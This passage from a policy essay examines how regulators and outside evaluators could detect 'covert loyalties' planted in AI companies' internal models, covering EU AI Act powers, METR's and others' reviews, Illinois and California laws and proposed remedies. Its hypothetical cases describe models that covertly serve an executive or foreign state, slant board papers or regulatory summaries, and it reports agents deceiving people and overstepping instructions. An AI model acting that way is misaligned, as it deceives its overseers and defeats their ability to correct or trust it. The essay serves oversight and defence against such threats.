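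The rules on evidence matter more than the list of risks for case D, in which a model covertly favours the company in material for regulators. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This looks stricter than SB 53, which has a good-faith exemption. An employee who signed a slanted summary without comparing it with the original test results might have been honest but negligent, in which case the company could still be fined.

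### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act that summer, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but left this date unchanged (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The Office's powers are meant to escalate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can first demand technical documents, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the company to reduce the risks or to restrict or withdraw the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect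 AI models, block market access*, reports that the Office can evaluate models before release, which would be especially valuable for a model still in internal use.

These powers go well beyond the confidential summaries that California receives. They could give a reviewer much of what they would need to look for a covert loyalty, although Article 92 doesn't expressly grant access to activations or to logs of staff conversations. The company could challenge any demand by arguing that its internal model isn't covered.

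Under Article 101, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. Under both laws, the company pays the fine, not the executive who ordered a covert loyalty.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models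 once they are on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its requests, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. It isn't publicly known whether any of the requests covered models used only in-house. If the Commission asked about those models directly, companies would have to state their legal position, even if they refused to answer the rest.

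The AI Office has limited capacity for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the powers took effect. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But even a much larger team would struggle to find an internal model that its developer hadn't disclosed.

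The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its most practical way to learn about case B. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. An engineer in Dublin who reported the loyalty through the channel could rely on those protections against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the channel, but would probably have to rely on American law.

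## Outside reviews that companies have allowed

Outsiders have had most of their direct contact with internal models through reviews that developers agreed to. METR has carried out the most extensive of these reviews and has seen far more than the summaries that California receives. But a company that agrees to a review can also help set the terms, which is a serious problem if the company's leaders are the suspects.

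### Four companies and their internal models

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in-house. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise covered each company as a whole, so METR could examine a model whether or not its developer planned to sell it. A system card, by contrast, covers a model around the time of its release. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

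Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR also ran its own tests, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

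METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, and the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose. They received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit its reports for approval.

The companies still had considerable power over the process. Any of them could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. They could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relations with the companies to do this work. It admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

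METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have kept a large one going if the company had tried hard to find and stop it.

### Did the assessment cover planted loyalties?

METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". It did not set out to look for loyalties planted by people. In case B, where engineers make a research agent loyal to the chief executive, the chief executive knows what the agent is for and has given permission. The infiltrator in case A also knows. A loyal agent would meet METR's definition only if it started an operation that no person knew about or had authorised.

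METR considered what the companies' training methods rewarded and collected incidents from public and private reports. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is mild evidence against the kind of ambitious loyal agent Forethought fears, but almost no evidence about whether an agent is giving one executive's projects slightly more computing power.

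METR's conclusion also assumes that the company wants to stop the agents. In case A, a company would probably try to stop them once it suspected an infiltrator. In case B, the chief executive could decide that there was nothing to investigate.

### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

METR's second exercise ran from mid-August to late October 2026 and covered only Anthropic. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a much narrower question than in the first exercise. According to the passages thezvi quotes, METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

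METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything, so the public version lacks most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose what kind of access it had received, that material was missing, and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

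Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to withhold a training method. METR had also seen the redacted passages, so Anthropic couldn't use the redactions to hide anything from METR. But the public can't read that evidence and has to trust METR's judgement about it.

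Outsiders learned from the assessment about models they might otherwise never have heard of. The Indian Express reports that METR identified a model called "Unreleased 2022" in addition to the three recent ones. METR received these code names from Anthropic and understood that the company used different ones internally. This could complicate a search for a covert loyalty, because a reviewer who found an internal message about a strange training run might struggle to tell whether it referred to a model they had already tested.

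### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also writes assessments of the risks from its models and asks METR to review them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. It shared an unredacted report again when METR (2026) reviewed its sabotage risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

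METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, but it does not find that the risk was high. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

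Anthropic's next report came out in August. According to its *Updates*, METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. By mid-October, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's report also refers to two internal models. The company therefore didn't limit the report to products.

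None of these three subjects is a loyalty that someone planted in a model. A review of misalignment could still find evidence of one, but the reviewer starts from the company's own account of the danger. If that account omits the possibility that the chief executive tampered with a model, the reviewer could assess every argument in the report without considering that possibility.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

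On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies as a first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

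The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies. The worry is reasonable, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. As a further precaution, METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

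METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted content. These terms are much better than those of the 11-week assessment, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded work.

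Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR was the only organisation in the top tier when the company announced them. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open.

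Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's employees are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, around the time California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The organisations' first assessments cover models in training and in internal use. OpenAI offers the organisations some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

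A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

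These are useful projects, and no law required OpenAI to start them. However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed project is narrower. Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

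Assessors also have restricted contact with staff. They can't read OpenAI's Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

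Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were less hopeful. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three know the company well, but they are in a dispute with it. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

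By early December, outside reviewers had begun work under both companies' promises. Apollo's two reports were still to come, and Transluce planned to return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a court can't force a company to comply.

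OpenAI says that its four assessors support its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". It is unclear whether four groups with separate research projects also count as the external auditor. It is also not publicly known whether any of the six companies had set up a new board committee by December.

The committee could be the most useful part of the accord for case B. Independent directors could use it to hire the auditor, receive the findings before management does and decide when the work is finished. If the chief executive sat on the committee or chose its members, it would offer much less protection. The auditor's task also matters, because an auditor of internal controls might confirm that two people must approve every training run, which would be valuable, but could do so without testing any models.

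### Five points of comparison

How much a reviewer can find depends on who chooses the reviewer, which models the company discloses, what access it gives, who may publish and who can end the review. "Unclear" in the table means the terms are not publicly known.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Models disclosed | Access | Who may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR ran it; each company chose to take part | Each company's most capable internal models | Models, chains of thought, private information | METR, using only private information that companies approved | Any company could leave silently before approving disclosures |
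| METR's 11 weeks of Anthropic data | Anthropic | Several unreleased models, under code names | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR, after unlimited redactions | Unclear |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Anthropic | Those covered in Anthropic's report | Unredacted reports and other private material in earlier reviews | METR | Unclear |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Those METR can find in the systems open to it | Close to that of the risk assessment teams | METR, after narrow redactions | Unclear |
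| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Selected models and training runs | Agreed material and some staff | The assessors, after redactions and with limits on some results | Some have fixed terms; rules for ending early are unclear |
| White House Accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A company can stop complying, since the accord is voluntary |

The embedded team at Anthropic has the best terms overall, mainly because it can look for things that nobody thought to give it. The Frontier Risk Report covered more companies and could be published without final approval, but each company decided what private evidence readers would see.

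In every arrangement with known terms, the developer chose the reviewer or could refuse to take part. METR reduces the resulting conflict of interest by taking no payment for this work, though it accepts access and tokens (free use of models) from companies. Donors committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it still depends on developers for access.

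### When the chief executive is the suspect

If the chief executive in case B wanted to look open to scrutiny without exposing the loyal research agent, the simplest way would be to invite an honest reviewer to study something else. A biosecurity group could spend six weeks testing what the agent knows about viruses and publish a careful report that had nothing to do with the agent's loyalty.

The chief executive could also leave the agent off the list of models, or hand over a copy from before the loyalty was added. This would be easiest in a review like the Frontier Risk Report, where the company identifies its most capable models and provides access to them. An embedded reviewer might find the agent in the company's internal tools or hear engineers mention it. But a reviewer with the same access as the risk team could see only what that team can see, and a chief executive hiding the agent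 from reviewers would presumably hide it from the risk team too.

An engineer who had helped plant the loyalty might want to confess. Under Anthropic's terms, the engineer could walk over to a METR employee's desk. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, an engineer who wasn't on the approved list would have to wait while Apollo contacted the company, which in case B could alert the chief executive. Apollo also couldn't publish what the engineer said unless the company formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If the company refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers might not learn what the company had refused to confirm.

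Apollo's assessment still comes closest of these reviews to a search for a covert loyalty. It covers whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and Apollo will see selected training data and records of training interventions. Examples that rewarded an agent for favouring one executive would look odd to almost anyone who read them.

The phrase "developers' intentions" poses a problem, however. The engineers and the chief executive intended the agent to be loyal, so a reviewer who read the phrase narrowly would find nothing wrong. The same problem arises under SB 53 when someone has to decide whether an obedient model is evading its developer's control. Apollo could avoid it by asking whether the agent behaves as the board and the rest of the staff believe it does.

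Even a reviewer with a right to publish may not see everything. Anthropic, for example, does not let METR see legally privileged information. At a company with the same rule, the chief executive could ask its lawyers to investigate the agent and then withhold their report. American law generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so training records wouldn't become privileged just because a lawyer had read them. But the company could argue for months about what is privileged while the agent kept working.

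As a last resort, the chief executive could end the review. A company could have withdrawn from the Frontier Risk Report without the public knowing that it had ever taken part. Quietly removing six embedded evaluators after announcing their arrival would be much harder, and journalists would want to know why they had left. The chief executive therefore has a strong reason to let them stay, unless they are about to find something more damaging than the bad publicity from removing them.

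A reviewer would be safer if someone other than the chief executive could appoint them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might fill this role. It has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors. The trust can ask for an external review but had not yet done so, according to thezvi's post on the August report.

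## Laws and proposals that would extend review to internal models

METR and the other outside reviewers are at Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California passed a law the same year that sets rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Several proposals in Congress would go further, but none had become law by late November, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

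### What an Illinois auditor has to check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act shares most of its definitions with SB 53, so it covers the same large developers and kinds of catastrophe. Its main addition is section 10(d), which requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

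Lawyers describe this duty differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to audits of AI models, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) refers to audits of a developer's compliance. The statute supports the second description, because Section 10(d) doesn't require the auditor to test a model. It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which more naturally means documents than a working copy of a research agent.

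The audit still covers more than whether the company follows its own framework. Section 10 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. To check these, an auditor would sometimes have to compare the company's claims with its test results. In case D, where a model covertly favours the company in material for regulators, an auditor could discover the slant by asking for the original results of the three failed safety tests, but only if those tests concerned catastrophic risk.

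The audit includes models that stay inside the company, because the framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. How closely the auditor examines them depends largely on what the company has promised. Suppose its framework requires that two people who don't report to the chief executive approve every training run on a frontier model. The company does 400 runs in a year, and the chief executive orders one of them without that approval. An auditor who examines 40 runs at random has a 10% chance of picking that one. With five unapproved runs, the chance of picking at least one is about 41%. An auditor who compared the approvals with the computing cluster's complete usage records would find all five, unless someone had altered the records.

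The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry them out. In case B, where engineers make a research agent loyal to the chief executive, an auditor who didn't find the loyalty could still report that the head of safety has no power to stop a run that the chief executive wants.

However, the company chooses and pays the auditor and receives the report first. It then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. The audit doesn't cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. Under the Act's definition, a model that only employees use is never deployed, so a developer that released nothing could argue that this period never began.

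A company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, so Case C, where an advisory model slants board papers, would remain almost entirely outside the law.

### California's rules for auditors

California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations must have expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, so they could test a model as well as inspect a company's procedures. SB 813 doesn't limit their work to released models.

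But the law also states that no developer has to engage an assessor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A company might still want an assessment because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from the company's AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises one early version of the bill with a stronger incentive, under which courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Either incentive works better for products than for internal models, which have no customers who might sue.

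According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029, meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 sets standards for these audits, but SB 53 doesn't require them, so a frontier developer can decline to have one. A search for a covert loyalty probably wouldn't count as a covered audit, in which case an organisation like METR could do the search without registering.

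AB 1405 requires the auditor to record material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available, a rule that would be useful in any review of internal models. If the chief executive in case B refused to let an auditor see the research agent's training data, the auditor would have to include the refusal in the report. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give that report only to the audited company, and an auditor can't record a gap without knowing that the agent exists.

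### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Anthropic's draft

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. According to Reason (2025), the bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit all relevant information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the fine for violations as at least $1 million a day.

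The bill bans deploying a system without complying, but the ban applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a research agent with a covert loyalty for years without breaking the ban. The agent's successors would face government testing if the company decided to sell them, but by then the agent might have served its principal through several generations of models.

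The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of a listed kind. This goes further than the Illinois audit because the evaluators would review the models themselves.

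The draft would also let the government seek to block a model's "release or use". In its ordinary meaning, "use" could include use by the developer's own staff. But this emergency power would apply only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Of the four cases, only case A, where an infiltrator makes a research agent loyal to a foreign state, comes close to meeting that condition. The draft's regular reviews could expose the loyalties in cases B and C, but the emergency power probably wouldn't stop them.

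Anthropic published the framework behind its draft in June 2026. It would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded developer that kept its best models private and sold nothing, even though that developer could avoid the revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

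Other federal proposals could reach internal models. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let a Commerce Department official license independent assessors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power applies to development, so it wouldn't depend on a release. Senate negotiators were discussing whether government auditors should test companies' products themselves, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters described the legislation as unlikely to become law because President Trump had suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

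| Law or proposal | Status by late November 2026 | What outsiders would examine | Models used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Compliance, including with the company's framework | Included through the framework |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Risks of models or systems, if a company asks | Not excluded |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Not excluded |
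| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not law | Information about models, and the models themselves | Outside the deployment ban |
| Anthropic's draft | Not law | Developers and their models | Probably included |
| Frontier Act | Not law | Companies' practices and responses to risks | Development power could reach them |

A federal law could also weaken state review. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and might override the Illinois audit requirement. That would be a good trade if federal evaluators tested internal models every few months, but not if Congress kept the override and weakened the federal reviews during negotiations.

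### A register of internal models

Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI also calls for greater visibility into internal deployments and for the power to investigate serious incidents.

Kwon and Casper complain that regulators don't know which internal models exist. As a first step, a developer could register each internal model above a set level of capability, with a short description of what staff use it for and what it can access. New York and Illinois already require large developers to identify themselves, so the extra form would be cheap. Testing a model to see whether it belongs on the register would cost more, and a company that wanted to keep a model off the register could test it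 less thoroughly.

A register would help most with cases A and B, because a reviewer would know to ask about the research agent. In case D, a regulator could use it to ask for the original test results of a particular model. The register would help with case C only if its threshold were low enough to include the assistant that drafts the board papers. Training compute would be a poor basis for the threshold, since a fairly small model can write a slanted briefing.

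Registration doesn't reveal a covert loyalty, and a dishonest chief executive could leave a model off the list. But failing to register a model is much easier to prove than a catastrophic risk. If an engineer told the state about an unlisted research agent, a prosecutor would only have to show that the agent existed and met the registration threshold.

### Review when internal use begins

METR wants companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with drug companies, which submit their plans to a regulator before a trial. That comparison would support making some of this testing compulsory.

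The law would still have to define when internal use begins. Stix and colleagues distinguish between privileged access to an internal system, by people or by other AI systems, and its privileged application to valuable work such as automating AI research. Either could trigger a review. A review might begin when a model first gets permission to start training runs, which would cover the agents in cases A and B, or when the chief executive's office first uses it to prepare board papers, which would cover the adviser in case C. A third trigger, for models that help prepare regulatory filings, would cover case D.

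The main drawback of requiring outside review before internal use is delay. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days before it delivered its final report. If a company trained eight internal models a year and had to wait 18 days before using each one, it would lose 144 days. A more practical rule would let a small group start using the model under close monitoring during the review, and require the model to pass before it got wider use or new permissions. Staff would lose less time, though a covertly loyal agent could do some damage during those 18 days.

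Someone could add a covert loyalty after the review, so the company would also need to report changes to the model's prompts, permissions and training, and the reviewer would have to check some of those changes without notice.

### Inspectors who don't need an invitation

Kwon and Casper also point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. An inspector with a similar legal right to work inside an AI company could look at a new model without waiting for a scheduled audit. In cases B and C, this would stop the chief executive from choosing the date of the review or ending it early. In case D, the inspector could read the test results before the company's model summarised them. An inspector could also help an honest company find the infiltrator in case A, though the company's own security team might be better placed.

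The hardest part of inspection would be finding skilled people. Six inspectors at each of five developers would cost $15 million a year, assuming $500,000 per inspector including equipment and training. That is small compared with the billions these companies borrow or raise, but a government might struggle to find 30 people who could do this work and would turn down a developer's salary.

Inspectors would also need authority over lesser risks as well as catastrophic ones. If they could act only on a threat of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, they might read a slanted board paper and recognise what had happened, but have no legal grounds to pursue it.

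### Protection for more employees

SB 53 and the Illinois law give their strongest whistleblower protection to employees whose job covers the risk of critical safety incidents. Tam describes a Connecticut law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft would also protect whistleblowers.

A wider rule could protect every employee and contractor who reports that someone has hidden a model's real purpose from the board, regulators or users. To be protected, an engineer in case B wouldn't have to predict a catastrophe, and an assistant who saw the extra sentence in the prompt in case C wouldn't have to be on the safety team. In case D, an employee could report an order to slant a summary even if the summary wasn't about catastrophic risk. The rule would help less in case A, where only the infiltrator knows, but a colleague who noticed something odd could come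 forward.

Protecting employees who report a loyalty that leaders ordered is probably the least burdensome way to learn about it. However, regulators would receive more mistaken reports, and some employees would disclose secrets unrelated to a loyalty. Limiting the protection to reports made to regulators, independent directors and approved evaluators would reduce both problems, though an employee who distrusted all three could go only to the press, without protection.

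### Records that are hard to alter

Forethought proposes a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model. A stronger version would also record the code, the person who started each run, the instructions to AI agents and the system prompts in use. It would help an investigator trace the infiltrator in case A or the engineers in case B. The investigator would need the prompts in case C and the original safety results in case D.

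The company could keep its data and send a regulator only a digital fingerprint of each file when it created the file. A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes, so ten million would take up only 320 megabytes. If someone later deleted a training file, the reviewer couldn't recover it but would know it was missing.

Keeping the original files for several years would cost far more, especially at a company that produces huge amounts of training data. A cheaper rule might require full copies for models that reach the register's threshold and only fingerprints for small experiments. Unless the company also kept the outputs of its small models, this rule would miss a loyalty that someone planted in a small model whose outputs later helped train a large one.

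### Tests for particular names

Kwon and colleagues note that a planted loyalty has a specific principal. A reviewer could start with Banerjee's list of about 25 likely candidates. A law could require reviewers to test registered models for favouritism towards the developer, its chief executive, and other people and governments on a confidential list.

The test would work best in cases B and C, because any sensible list would include the chief executive's name. In case A, it would work only if the list included the right state. For case D, the reviewer could give the model the same poor safety results twice, attributing them once to its own developer and once to a competitor, and compare the summaries.

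Testing 25 names at the stricter threshold from the earlier example, about 760 requests per name, would take 19,000 requests and cost $1,900 at an assumed 10 cents each. Reading unclear answers and investigating false alarms would cost much more. The test could still miss a loyalty that only a rare trigger activates. Publishing the list of names would be a mistake, because whoever planted a loyalty could train the model to hide it whenever those names appeared in an obvious test.

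### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that reviewers would learn valuable secrets. To address this, the Illinois law lets a company keep auditors on its premises, restrict their notes and copies, and require confidentiality. These rules are reasonable for an honest company, but in case B the chief executive could use a ban on notes to make it nearly impossible to compare 400 pieces of training data. A regulator should be able to settle disputes over these restrictions, and the auditor could keep working notes on a locked computer that never leaves the building.

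Security is a more serious objection because an inspector could be an infiltrator. Suppose 600 employees can reach a model's weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of working for a foreign state. The chance that at least one does is 45.1%. Six inspectors with the same risk would raise it to 45.5%. The numbers are invented, but a few carefully screened visitors would probably add little to the danger at a large company. They would add proportionally more at a company where only 20 people have access.

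A government store of several companies' models would be much more dangerous, since one theft could expose all of them. This is a reason to send reviewers to the models rather than require companies to send their most sensitive information to a central office. The Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but a single store would still attract foreign intelligence services interested in AI.

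### The burden on research

Frequent reviews would slow experiments that pose little danger, and a strict law could push researchers towards companies in other countries. Size thresholds exempt most universities and start-ups, but not a researcher at a large developer who trains 50 small models to study how deception arises, so a rule should also depend on what a model can do and what it can access.

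Companies could also waste time proving the same thing to several regulators. The Illinois law sensibly addresses this by letting a developer comply through a designated federal law that includes equivalent audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, reports that a company prepared for similar requirements. One thorough review that satisfied four regulators might take less of the company's time than four shallow ones, but if it missed a covert loyalty, all four regulators would miss it too.

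Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. Her objection is reasonable when applied to covert loyalties. Auditors still miss many hidden behaviours in test models, so a certificate that a model has no covert loyalty would provide very little assurance. A requirement to keep records and disclose gaps in access avoids this problem, because reviewers can check compliance without a reliable test for covert loyalties.

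### Who controls the reviewers

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois law bars financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as payment based on results. AB 1405 adds that auditors may not assess their own work or audit a subject they were responsible for at the company within the past 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor could now start discussing a job there as soon as the audit ends.

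Under a stronger arrangement, the regulator would assign auditors and charge developers for them. The chief executive in case B could then no longer choose the auditor. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its law, so charging them for audits would be a modest extension. Experts would still be in short supply, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to.

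Developers may also influence the rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley objected to AI companies "writing the regulations" for their industry. Anthropic's draft is open to this objection and deserves scrutiny, because Anthropic would be one of the companies under review. However, its provision for outside evaluators is more demanding than most current law.

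Government access creates a different danger, which is that officials could use a safety inspection to copy a model's capabilities, punish a company whose leaders had criticised them, or pressure staff to make a model loyal to the government. The last of these would be another version of case A, with the inspector as the infiltrator. The Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk even excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

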